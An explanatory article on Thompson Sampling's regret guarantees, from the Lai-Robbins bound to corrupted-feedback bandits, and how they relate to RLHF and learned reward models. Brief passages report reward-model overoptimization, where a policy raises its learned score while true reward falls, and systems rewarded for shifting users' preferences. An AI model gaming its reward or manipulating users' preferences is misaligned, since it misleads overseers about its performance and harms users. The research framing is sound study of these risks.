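# Does Thompson Sampling's optimal regret survive when the agent learns its reward from noisy, partly self-generated feedback?

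## Background: bandits, Thompson Sampling and agents that learn their reward

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent picks one of several options in each round and receives a reward that depends partly on chance. The options are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. The agent learns nothing about the arms it didn't pick. To find the best arm, it has to try the others, but its expected reward is lower in every round it picks a worse one.

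Thompson Sampling is one of the oldest rules for handling this trade-off. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where the arms are treatments. Academics then largely ignored it for decades. By the time *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the field, companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix had used it for tasks such as advertising and recommendation.

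The classical theory assumes that the agent observes the reward that matters, but a language model trained on human feedback learns from an estimate of it. Its developers collect judgements of its answers, fit a second model to predict them, and train the language model to score well on the predictions. The improved language model then writes the next answers to be judged.

### The Bernoulli bandit and regret

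In a Bernoulli bandit, each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent might play 100,000 rounds with two arms, A with a success rate of 0.9 and B with 0.8.

Regret is the expected reward lost over all rounds compared with always playing the truly best arm. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, multiply the gap between the best success rate and each arm's rate by the expected number of times the agent plays that arm, then sum over the arms. Each play of B loses 0.1 in expected reward, so regret here is a tenth of the expected number of plays of B. An agent that chooses by a fair coin toss every round has a regret of 5,000, and one that always plays B has the maximum regret of 10,000.

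Always playing the arm with the highest estimated rate can come close to that worst case. Suppose both estimates start at 0.5 and the agent tries B first and succeeds. B's estimate rises while A's stays at 0.5. Unless B has a run of failures, the agent never tries A, and B's estimate settles near 0.8, still above A's.

### Thompson Sampling by hand

Thompson Sampling avoids this trap by tracking the uncertainty in each estimate. For each arm, the agent holds a posterior, a probability distribution over the arm's success rate given the data so far. For 0-or-1 rewards, the convenient choice is a Beta(α, β) distribution. Beta(1, 1) is uniform between 0 and 1 and represents no prior knowledge of the rate. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The mean is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow.

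In each round the agent draws one value at random from each arm's posterior, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's counts with the result. Here is one possible history, with invented draws:

| Round | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Chance of playing A | Draws (A, B) | Arm played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.62, 0.35 | A | success |
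| 2 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.71, 0.84 | B | success |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(2, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55, 0.79 | B | failure |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1) | Beta(2, 2) | 0.70 | 0.81, 0.47 | A | success |

The agent enters round 5 with Beta(3, 1) for A and Beta(2, 2) for B, and plays A with probability 0.8. In round 2, the greedy strategy would have stayed with A, because its estimated reward was 2/3 and B's was 1/2. Thompson Sampling had a one in three chance of trying B, and it did. The two plays of B reduced total expected reward by 0.2.

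Thompson Sampling plays each arm with the posterior probability that it is the best, so it explores less as evidence accumulates. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The agent has good evidence that the first succeeds about 60% of the time and the second about 40%. It has barely tried the third, which it also estimates at 40%. Thompson Sampling plays them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second and third arms have the same estimate, but only the third has a realistic chance of being the best, because the agent has so little data on it.

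The agent draws a plausible *success rate*, not a simulated payout. The tutorial warns against confusing the two, which is a common mistake. An agent that simulated payouts would see B succeed and A fail in 8% of rounds (0.8 × 0.1) even if it knew both rates exactly, so it would never stop playing B.

### How much one observation is worth

How long the agent must keep trying B depends on how quickly B's results give B away. The measure for this is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which for two success rates is

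kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It gives the average evidence from one observation for rate p against rate q when p is true. Let B's true rate be 0.8, and let the rival hypothesis be that B succeeds 90% of the time, as A does. A success on B is slightly more likely under the rival hypothesis, so it moves the log-odds the wrong way, by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118. A failure is twice as likely under the truth and moves them the right way by ln 2 = 0.693. Successes make up 80% of the results, so the average is

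kl(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.044.

At that rate the agent needs roughly a hundred plays of B to reach odds of 100 to 1. The order of the arguments matters, since kl(0.9, 0.8) is about 0.037. The divergence kl(0.8, 0.9) is in the denominator of the lowest achievable growth rate of regret, which Kaufmann and colleagues proved Thompson Sampling attains. Noise in the labels can shrink this divergence, so the agent takes longer to reach any conclusion.

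### Agents that learn their reward

In the Bernoulli bandit, the agent observes the reward directly as a 0 or 1. In the tutorial's general form of Thompson Sampling, the agent can observe something else, such as a travel time, and a known function converts that observation into a reward. Nobody can write down such a function when the task is to answer a question well.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward function instead. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would judge a response to be. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. The language model is the policy, which assigns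 each prompt a distribution over responses.

The preferences usually come as comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into a numerical reward is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. If the bandit's rates of 0.9 and 0.8 were used directly as rewards, the better response would win only 52.5% of comparisons. Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the predictions, so the data cannot determine the zero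 point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, advises reading the formula as a local approximation to a more complicated process of judgement, rather than as a claim that human values are a single number.

Many developers repeat the whole procedure. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, set out the loop:

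1. Take a prompt, produce two responses, ask for a preference label, and add the result to the dataset.
2. Refit the reward model on all the data so far.
3. Update the policy using the new reward model, and return to step 1.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain why one round of RLHF is often not enough. As training changes the policy, it starts to produce text unlike any in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. Training the reward model on fresh comparisons of the new policy's output reduces this extrapolation.

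The loop also runs in commercial products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the chat model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team gathered conversations with the new model, had annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they were, fitted Bradley-Terry reward models and trained the next version. The team also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

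Li and colleagues treat RLHF as a contextual dueling bandit. The prompt is the context, the responses are the arms, and the agent plays two arms at once and learns only which one won. Bandit theory therefore applies in principle, but ordinary RLHF fits a single reward model and trains the policy against it, which is closer to the greedy strategy than to Thompson Sampling. The policy produces varied text, but the variation does not track uncertainty about the reward. A Thompson Sampling version would keep a posterior over reward models, draw one at random and act on it. Other designs explore through optimism. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that biases the fit towards reward models under which the achievable reward is high.

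### Three senses of "self-generated" feedback

An agent in such a loop learns from data that it helped to produce. This covers three situations, which differ greatly in how serious a problem they pose for the theory.

(a) *The agent chooses what gets judged, and an outsider judges it.* This is true of every bandit, since the agent sees results only for the arms it plays. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives the example of a lender whose algorithm learns about repayment only from people who received loans. The sample is skewed, but the labels come from outside and the algorithm does not distort them. RLHF with human annotators also belongs here. Developers deliberately make the data depend on the agent because, as Lambert notes, they assume that comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the current model or a closely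 related one.

(b) *The agent or its reward model supplies the judgement.* Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a language model grade its own responses and trained it on the grades. *What Is Missing* (2026) distinguishes a fixed judge, a frozen copy of the model, from a moving judge, the model under training, whose standards can shift with every update. Anthropic reports that its model Claude ranks possible responses, and that these rankings can be used to train future versions of Claude. The balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public, so it is hard to say how common the practice is across the industry. In ordinary RLHF the reward model also scores responses, but those scores only steer the policy, and the reward model still learns from outside labels. The problem specific to (b) starts when the system's own judgements enter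 the dataset as labels. In the two-arm example, if the agent credited B with a success based on its own estimate, B's count would rise exactly as it does after a real success.

(c) *The agent's behaviour changes the judge or the judging.* The label comes from outside the agent but is no longer independent of it. Pagan and colleagues describe news recommendations that shift readers' opinions, and a lender that makes default more likely by charging a supposedly risky borrower more interest. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the same point about AI systems and their users, and argues that treating preferences as static can reward a system for influencing them in ways users may not want. In bandit terms, B's success rate is no longer fixed but depends on how often the agent has played B.

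A single system can combine all three. At Meta, annotators judged responses from the company's own models, which is (a). The reward models also selected responses for a fine-tuning dataset, which comes close to (b). A user's decision to keep chatting may partly reflect habits that earlier versions of the character encouraged, which would be (c).

### What "carrying over" could mean

When an agent learns its reward, its regret can be measured in two ways. One uses the learned score, and the other, true regret, uses the reward people care about. Suppose a faulty reward model rates A at 0.85 and B at 0.95, while the true values remain 0.9 and 0.8. An agent that learns to play B almost every time has next to no regret by the learned score but a true regret of nearly 10,000, even though its exploration may have worked perfectly.

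Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the term overoptimization for the regime in which increasing the learned reward lowers the true reward. They stress that the true reward is never observed. To measure it, researchers therefore build an artificial setting in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people and smaller reward models learn from its labels.

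Practitioners have borrowed the tools of reinforcement learning more freely than its theorems. *Lecture 8*, from the teaching material for Lambert's book, says of RLHF that it inherited the optimizers without the guarantees of convergence. For Thompson Sampling the guarantee could survive to different degrees, and the true regret over T rounds tells them apart:

1. *The same constant.* Regret grows like c ln T, with the same c as when the agent sees the reward directly.
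2. *Logarithmic growth with a worse constant.* The agent pays more to learn, but going from 100,000 rounds to 200,000 still adds only about 6% to the loss.
3. *Growth slower than linear.* With regret proportional to √T, for instance, the same doubling adds 41%. The average loss per round still shrinks towards zero.
4. *None of these.* Regret grows in proportion to T. The agent keeps losing a fixed amount per round, and more data does not help.

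These grades describe only long-run growth, so an agent with a good grade can still lose a lot over a given number of rounds. For example, a bound of 1,000 × ln T belongs to the second grade, but over 100,000 rounds it allows a loss of about 11,500, more than the agent would lose by playing B every time.

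## Proofs for the original setting: the Lai-Robbins bound and how Thompson Sampling meets it

When the agent sees its rewards directly, the regret of Thompson Sampling on a Bernoulli bandit grows like c ln T, and no method that does well on every such bandit can have a smaller c. Lai and Robbins (1985) proved this lower bound in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, and Kaufmann and colleagues (2012) proved that Thompson Sampling matches it.

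### The Lai-Robbins bound

A lower bound on regret has to exclude methods that do well by luck. An agent that plays A in every round, whatever happens, has no regret in the running example. If the two success rates were swapped, it would lose 0.1 in every round. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only methods whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T, however small the power, on every problem in the class. In symbols, R(T) = o(T^a) for every a > 0 and every set of success rates. Kaufmann and colleagues call such methods strongly consistent. (Lai and Robbins used "consistent" on its own for a weaker property, that the average reward per round approaches the best arm's.)

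Let N_a(T) be the number of times the agent plays arm a in T rounds, μ_a that arm's success rate and μ* the best rate. For every strongly consistent method and every arm a worse than the best,

lim inf E[N_a(T)] / ln T ≥ 1 / kl(μ_a, μ*) as T → ∞.

So in the long run, the agent has to play each bad arm at least about ln T / kl(μ_a, μ*) times. Each play adds the gap Δ_a = μ* − μ_a to the regret, so regret grows at least like c ln T, where c is the sum of Δ_a / kl(μ_a, μ*) over the bad arms.

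### Deriving the bound

The proof uses a technique called change of measure, which compares two worlds. In the real world, A succeeds 90% of the time and B 80%. The alternative world differs only in that B succeeds 90.1% of the time, which makes B the best arm. A strongly consistent agent has to play B rarely in the real world and nearly always in the alternative one. It can tell the two worlds apart only from B's results, because A behaves identically in both.

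As a rough calculation, suppose that in the alternative world the agent wrongly gives up on B with probability p. It then loses 0.001 in almost every round, so its expected regret is about 0.001 × T × p. For this to grow more slowly than any power of T, p can hardly be larger than 1/T. The agent therefore needs odds of about T to 1 against the alternative world, or log-odds of about ln T, before it gives up on B. In the real world each play of B adds kl(0.8, 0.901) ≈ 0.0455 to the log-odds on average, so the agent needs about ln T / 0.0455 plays.

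Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, give a short rigorous version:

1. Add up the expected evidence for the real world against the alternative over T rounds. Each play of B contributes kl(0.8, 0.901), while plays of A and the agent's own random draws contribute nothing. The total is E[N_B(T)] × kl(0.8, 0.901).
2. A summary of the data cannot separate the worlds better than the data can. Take as the summary the share of rounds in which the agent plays B, and let its expected value be p in the real world and q in the alternative. Then E[N_B(T)] × kl(0.8, 0.901) ≥ kl(p, q).
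3. Strong consistency forces p towards 0. It also forces 1 − q below T^(a−1) for any a > 0, once T is large enough. Since kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) ln(1/(1 − q)) − ln 2, the right-hand side is at least roughly (1 − a) ln T.
4. Divide by ln T and let T grow. Then let a shrink to 0 and B's alternative rate fall from 0.901 towards 0.9. What remains is the bound, with kl(0.8, 0.9) in the denominator.

Lai and Robbins originally worked directly with the likelihood ratio of B's results and proved a slightly stronger result. For any fixed fraction below one, such as 90%, the probability that the agent has played B less than that fraction of ln T / kl(0.8, 0.9) times tends to zero as T grows. An agent therefore cannot meet the bound by testing B heavily in a few runs and skipping the tests in the others.

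### The running example

With kl(0.8, 0.9) ≈ 0.0444, the constant c is 0.1/0.0444, or about 2.25. Over 100,000 rounds, ln T is 11.5, so the leading term gives 259 plays of B, or about 26 units of regret out of a possible 10,000. Ten times as many rounds would add about 5 units.

A good method can lose less than 26, because the bound concerns the ratio of regret to ln T as T goes to infinity and doesn't set a minimum at any finite T. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the distribution with largest mean*, call the belief that it does a false folk theorem, common among practitioners. Garivier and colleagues show that the next term in the best achievable regret is negative and of order ln(ln T). At 100,000 rounds, ln(ln T) is 2.4 and ln T is 11.5, so the correction can matter.

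They also plotted Thompson Sampling's regret on a problem with six arms, with success rates from 0.005 to 0.05, averaged over 500 runs. Regret was close to linear at first and could reach the Lai-Robbins line only if T was extremely large. They distinguish an initial phase in which the agent plays all arms about equally, a transition, and a final phase in which regret grows logarithmically. With many arms, the agent may never reach the final phase in practice.

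### From Thompson's proposal to a proof

Thompson's 1933 paper gave an exact formula for the probability that one treatment beats another given the successes and failures so far, but no bound on regret. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) reproduces the formula. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) quotes Thompson as seeing "no objection to the use of data, however meagre" as a guide until more came in. The statistician Don Berry, interviewed in *Celebrating 70* (2012), points out that Thompson did not quite propose a random draw for each patient. Thompson wrote of fixing the fraction of patients who would get each treatment until more evidence arrived, and conceded that the rule was not the best possible.

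Robbins introduced regret in 1952, but much of the early work instead averaged performance over a prior. In 1979 John Gittins found the optimal rule for that approach when rewards are discounted, meaning that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. His rule does not solve the regret problem. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) explains that Gittins's rule may play the best arm only finitely many times, and that without discounting it can do far worse than Thompson Sampling.

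Lai and Robbins gave the first methods that attain their bound. These methods use upper confidence bounds, which means the agent judges each arm by the highest success rate still compatible with the data. The original formulas were hard to compute. In 2002 Peter Auer and colleagues published a simple version, UCB1, with a regret guarantee that holds at every T. For two arms, the guarantee's leading term is (8/Δ) ln T, or about 920 in the running example, which is 35 times the Lai-Robbins figure. Later methods such as KL-UCB brought the leading term down to the Lai-Robbins figure by replacing the squared gap with the KL divergence.

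Olivier Chapelle and Lihong Li reported in 2011 that the regret of Thompson Sampling in experiments was comparable to the Lai-Robbins bound, but the theory guaranteed only that the average loss per round would shrink to zero. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved the first logarithmic bound, which for two arms is of order ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. It grows with T at the same rate as the Lai-Robbins bound, but its constant is far too large. Their proof begins by allowing 24 ln T/Δ² plays of the worse arm, about 27,600 in the running example, where the Lai-Robbins term is 259. It was still unknown whether Thompson Sampling attained the optimal constant.

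### The Kaufmann-Korda-Munos theorem

Kaufmann and colleagues settled the question for Bernoulli rewards and a uniform prior. Their Theorem 1 states that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C, which depends on ε and the success rates but not on T, such that

R(T) ≤ (1 + ε) × Σ Δ_a (ln T + ln ln T) / kl(μ_a, μ*) + C,

where the sum runs over the bad arms. After division by ln T, the ln ln T term and C vanish as T grows. Since ε can be as small as one likes, the growth constant is exactly the Lai-Robbins constant. The theorem holds for each fixed set of success rates. The uniform prior is part of the agent's procedure, and nobody has to assume that nature drew the rates from it.

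The standard proof for upper confidence bounds does not work for Thompson Sampling. It divides the plays of B into those where A's index is below A's true rate of 0.9 and those where B's index is above that rate. Confidence bounds are wide enough that the first case almost never happens, and the second stops happening once B has enough plays. But a Thompson draw has no such upward bias, so even after a million plays of A, about half the draws from A's posterior are below 0.9. Counting those rounds as possible mistakes would give a bound of about T/2 on the plays of B.

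To fix this, the proof compares the draws with a lower bar. In round t, the bar is 0.9 − √(6 ln t / N_A), where N_A is the number of times the agent has played A. If the agent plays B, then either A's draw is below the bar or B's draw is above it.

**A's draw is below the bar.** To bound how often this happens, the proof uses an identity that links the Beta and binomial distributions. After n plays with s successes, the posterior is Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), and for any y

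P(draw ≤ y) = P(n + 1 tosses of a coin with success rate y give at least s + 1 successes).

For instance, after two successes in two plays the posterior is Beta(3, 1), and both sides equal y³. The identity lets us bound the probability of a low draw by comparing two sets of coin tosses, A's real results at rate 0.9 and imaginary ones at the lower rate y. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average of independent results strays far from its mean, shows that the tosses at the lower rate seldom produce more successes. Provided A has had enough plays, the probability of a low draw in round t is at most t^(−3/2). These probabilities add up to less than 3 over all rounds.

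**B's draw is above the bar.** The proof replaces the draw with a high quantile of B's posterior, which the draw exceeds with probability 1/(t ln T). The rounds where this happens add at most two plays in total. The quantile behaves like an upper confidence bound and never exceeds the KL-UCB index, so the existing analysis applies. After about (1 + ε)(ln T + ln ln T)/kl(0.8, 0.9) plays of B, the quantile is rarely above the bar, which gives the theorem's leading term.

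Both parts work only if the agent has played A often, since otherwise the bar is far below 0.9.

### Why the best arm is rarely starved

An upper confidence bound algorithm keeps trying an arm it has rarely played, because the arm's bound stays high while data are scarce. Under Thompson Sampling, a run of early failures can keep the best arm from being played for a long time. Suppose B's draws have settled near 0.8 and A, the best arm, has failed in each of its first three plays. A's posterior is then Beta(1, 4), and a draw from it exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. On average, the agent takes about 625 rounds to play A again.

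An arm that succeeds 90% of the time fails three times in a row with probability 0.001, so this adds only about 0.6 to the expected number of plays of B. Each further failure multiplies the wait by five and divides the probability by ten, so the expected number of extra plays halves each time.

Proposition 1 of Kaufmann and colleagues makes this precise. It states that for some b between 0 and 1, the probabilities that A has had at most t^b plays by round t add up to a finite number over all t. For two arms the proof runs as follows:

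1. If A has had at most t^b plays by round t, then at some point the agent went without playing A for roughly t^(1−b) rounds.
2. Throughout that stretch it played B. By the halfway point B's posterior is narrow, and its draws almost certainly stay below 0.85, midway between the two rates.
3. A's posterior does not change during the stretch, because no new results for A come in. Its draws are independent repeats from one distribution, and the stretch lasts only as long as they all lose to B's.
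4. For most records that A could have, the chance of this shrinks exponentially with the length of the stretch. Records bad enough to be exceptions are so rare that the sum stays finite.

With more than two arms, a bad arm that the agent has hardly tried can interrupt the stretch. Kaufmann and colleagues handle this by induction on the number of arms already played often enough for their draws to be reliable, an idea from Agrawal and Goyal.

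The proposition is enough to prove the limiting result, but it guarantees little at realistic horizons. For rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the proof's constants require b to be below about 0.028, so t^b is still under 1.4 in round 100,000. The theorem's constant C is also large. With ε = 0.1, one component alone allows 13,600 extra plays of B, or 1,360 units of regret. The theorem therefore establishes how fast regret eventually grows, but not that an agent loses about 26 units in 100,000 rounds.

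### Simulations

The better evidence for realistic horizons is experimental. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated two problems with two arms over 10,000 rounds, averaging over 20,000 runs. The first used the running example's rates of 0.9 and 0.8, for which the Lai-Robbins leading term at that horizon is about 21. The second used rates of 0.25 and 0.2, where the smaller gap raises the term to about 66. They compared Thompson Sampling with UCB, KL-UCB and Bayes-UCB, which uses a posterior quantile as its index. Thompson Sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB throughout, and lower regret than Bayes-UCB at longer horizons. All three had much lower regret than UCB.

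A harder test had ten arms, the best with a success rate of 0.1 and the others between 0.01 and 0.05. It was run 50,000 times, for 20,000 rounds each. The leading term of the Lai-Robbins bound is about 173 for this test. The methods with an optimal constant had average regret close to the Lai-Robbins line and sometimes below it, and Thompson Sampling had the lowest average. Regret varied from run to run. Thompson Sampling was also the easiest to run, because it needs one random draw per arm, while KL-UCB has to solve an optimisation problem.

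These results suggest that the large constants come more from the method of proof than from the algorithm's behaviour. However, the results cover only three sets of success rates, all with clean Bernoulli rewards.

### A bound that holds whatever the gaps

The Lai-Robbins constant grows without limit as the arms' success rates get closer. With rates of 0.9 and 0.899, the leading term at 100,000 rounds is more than 2,000, although always playing the worse arm would give a regret of only 100. The logarithmic formula is therefore not a useful estimate of regret in this case.

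Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that the regret of Thompson Sampling with N arms is at most of order √(NT ln T), with a multiplier that is the same for every set of success rates, however small the gaps between them. The paper also gives a second, simpler proof of the optimal constant.

Its central step compares the chances of playing B and A in a single round. Let y be a threshold between the two success rates, and let p be the probability that A's draw exceeds y. If B's draw is below y, as it usually is once B has enough plays, the agent can play B only when A's draw is also below y. The chance of playing B is then at most (1 − p)/p times the chance of playing A. Since p changes only when the agent plays A, summing over the rounds gives at most an expected 1/p − 1 plays of B for each play of A. This is the waiting time from the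 starvation example, and it shrinks rapidly as the agent plays A more.

With thresholds close to the true rates, the argument yields the Lai-Robbins constant. With thresholds a third of the way from each rate toward the other, it yields regret of order ln T/Δ for each bad arm. To get a bound that doesn't depend on the gaps, Agrawal and Goyal split the arms at a gap of √(N ln T / T), which is about 0.015 for two arms and 100,000 rounds. Arms with smaller gaps add at most √(NT ln T) to the regret in total, however often the agent plays them. For arms with larger gaps, the ln T/Δ terms add up to at most the same order.

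This guarantee is close to the best possible, because for any method there is some problem on which regret reaches at least √(NT)/20, as Garivier and colleagues show in rederiving an earlier result. The guarantee for Thompson Sampling exceeds that rate by a factor of order √(ln T), and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the same bound for Beta priors. *MOTS* (2020) removes the factor by changing the sampling distribution, and for Gaussian rewards one of its variants also keeps the optimal logarithmic constant. According to *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013), the regret of ordinary Thompson Sampling, averaged over problems drawn from the agent's own prior, is at most 14√(NT) for any prior. That average is informative only if the prior describes the problems the agent will meet.

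### What the proofs assume

These theorems still apply when the agent only chooses which arms outsiders judge. The proofs let each choice depend on all earlier results, so uneven sampling alone does not invalidate the guarantees. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (2021) shows that a version that processes results in batches also keeps logarithmic regret, but it does not prove that this version achieves the optimal constant.

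The proofs do rely on five other assumptions:

1. *Independent rewards.* Given the arm, each result is independent of all earlier ones. The lower bound adds up evidence play by play, and Hoeffding's inequality fails if results share their errors. A hundred copies of one mistaken label would count as a hundred observations.
2. *Fixed means.* B succeeds 80% of the time in round 1 and in round 100,000, however often the agent has played it. Old successes and failures therefore remain valid evidence about the arm.
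3. *Labels equal to rewards.* The 0 or 1 that the agent adds to its counts is the reward by which people measure its regret. In their first paper Agrawal and Goyal relax this slightly. If a reward is a fraction such as 0.7, the agent tosses a coin that succeeds 70% of the time and records the outcome. The recorded successes have the same mean as the rewards, so their logarithmic bound still holds.
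4. *Correct likelihood.* The agent's model of how results arise includes the true process. The Beta update treats each result as a Bernoulli draw with one unknown rate per arm, which is exactly how the bandit works.
5. *Exact posterior.* In every round the agent makes a fresh draw from the true posterior. The identity linking Beta and binomial distributions depends on this, and Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that their proof leans heavily on special properties of the Beta distribution. For more complex models they suggest drawing from the posterior by simulation, which their theorem does not cover.

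## Proofs for noisy labels: when noise only slows learning and when it misleads

The proofs for the original setting assume that the label the agent records is the reward itself. Human judgements rarely meet that condition, and how their errors are spread across the arms matters more than how many there are. If raters err at random and at the same rate on every arm, and are right more often than wrong, Thompson Sampling still finds the best arm, and its regret still grows like ln T, with a larger constant. If the errors differ between arms, a worse arm can receive better labels, and the agent may settle on it permanently.

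### Corrupt bandits

Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, study a bandit in which the agent earns a true reward but sees only a label. Each arm a has its own feedback channel, described by a function g_a that maps the arm's true success rate μ_a to its mean label, λ_a = g_a(μ_a). The agent knows these functions but not the success rates. Regret is measured in true rewards.

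Their main example is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. Respondents use a private coin toss to decide how to answer, so no single answer gives anyone away. Suppose that a true 1 produces the label 1 with probability p₁, and a true 0 produces the label 0 with probability p₀. Then

g(x) = 1 − p₀ + (p₀ + p₁ − 1)x.

The slope p₀ + p₁ − 1 is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels that have nothing to do with the reward.

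The lower bound has the same form as that of Lai and Robbins. For every method that is strongly consistent across all problems with the given channels,

lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δ_a / kl(λ_a, g_a(μ*)) as T → ∞,

where the sum runs over the bad arms. The change-of-measure argument carries over almost unchanged. In the alternative world, where B's true rate is slightly above 0.9, B's labels average slightly more than g_B(0.9), so each play of B yields about kl(λ_B, g_B(0.9)) of evidence. Random labelling errors can only lower this figure, because a label made from a reward cannot separate two hypotheses better than the reward itself.

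If g_B rises and then falls, λ_B and g_B(0.9) can be equal. The divergence is then zero, and the agent cannot distinguish B from a better arm, however much data it collects on B. Gajane and colleagues therefore require each channel to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

### Thompson Sampling with a known channel

Their version of Thompson Sampling, TS-CF (for "corrupted feedback"), keeps its posterior on the labels and converts to true rewards only when it compares the arms:

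1. Start with a uniform Beta(1, 1) distribution for each arm's mean label.
2. In each round, draw a value θ_a from every arm's distribution.
3. Convert each draw into a true success rate, g_a⁻¹(θ_a), and play the arm with the highest result.
4. Observe the label and add it to that arm's count of successes or failures.

Suppose 40% of A's labels are wrong and 10% of B's, so g_A(x) = 0.4 + 0.2x and g_B(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. If the agent draws 0.56 for A and 0.73 for B, the converted values are 0.80 and about 0.79. TS-CF therefore plays A, while ordinary Thompson Sampling would play B.

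Gajane and colleagues prove that for every ψ > 0 there is a constant C, independent of T, such that

R(T) ≤ (1 + ψ) Σ Δ_a ln T / kl(λ_a, g_a(μ*)) + C.

TS-CF therefore attains the lower bound. The proof adapts Agrawal and Goyal's, with the thresholds placed between λ_a and g_a(μ*) on the label scale. Like the earlier theorem, the result concerns the long-run growth of regret and gives little information about any particular horizon.

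### Errors that all arms share

Suppose every label in the running example is wrong with the same probability, whichever arm produced it. The last column gives the leading term of the bound, c ln T, for T = 100,000 rounds.

| Wrong labels | Mean label of A | Mean label of B | Divergence | Constant c | Leading term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.0444 | 2.25 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.0196 | 5.1 | 59 |
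| 40% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.0008 | 122 | 1,410 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | none | none |

The agent needs a little over twice as many plays of B when 10% of labels are wrong, and 54 times as many when 40% are wrong. The larger increase is mostly because the gap between the label means shrinks to a fifth of its original size. The evidence per observation shrinks roughly with the square of the gap, which accounts for a factor of 25. The remaining factor of about two comes from greater randomness in the labels, which are now close to coin tosses.

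The agent doesn't need to know the error rate in these cases. When all arms share one increasing channel, converting the draws doesn't change their order, so TS-CF and ordinary Thompson Sampling on the raw labels choose the same arm every time. Ordinary Thompson Sampling is therefore already optimal for this problem. Its guarantee drops from the first grade to the second because regret is still logarithmic but has a worse constant.

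The channel does have to be increasing. If 60% of labels are wrong, A's labels average 0.42 and B's 0.44, and the agent learns to play B. TS-CF would recover by inverting the labels if it were told that most of them were wrong.

Some systems add such errors on purpose. Under ε-local differential privacy, changing a user's true answer can change the probability of any label by a factor of at most e^ε. Randomised response does this with an error rate of 1/(1 + e^ε), so 10% wrong labels correspond to ε ≈ 2.2 and 40% to ε ≈ 0.4. Gajane and colleagues simulated values of ε from 1/8 to 8 with ten arms and 100,000 rounds. Regret fell as ε rose, with little change below 1/4 or above 4. They attribute the flat stretches to tiny changes in the privacy requirement. A simpler explanation for the low end is that the run ends before the agent has learned much, since at ε = 1/4 the leading term is about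 33,000, more than three times the largest possible loss.

### Errors that differ between arms

In another of their experiments, the best of ten arms has a true rate of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.8. The best arm's labels are wrong 40% of the time and the others' only 10%, so the best arm's labels average 0.58 and the others' average 0.74.

Ordinary Thompson Sampling treats the labels as rewards, and because it is optimal for the labels, it rarely plays the best arm. Kaufmann and colleagues' theorem, applied to the labels, limits the plays of that arm to about ln T / kl(0.58, 0.74), or roughly 190 in 100,000 rounds. In nearly all the remaining rounds the agent loses 0.1, so true regret is close to the maximum of 10,000. Longer runs make the agent more certain that the wrong arm is best.

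For TS-CF, which knows the channels, the leading term is about 530. The best arm's 40% error rate does not affect this figure, because the bound depends on how fast the agent can reject the bad arms, whose labels are fairly clean. In 1,000 runs of the experiment by Gajane and colleagues, TS-CF and a matching version of KL-UCB outperformed the standard algorithms by a margin that grew with time.

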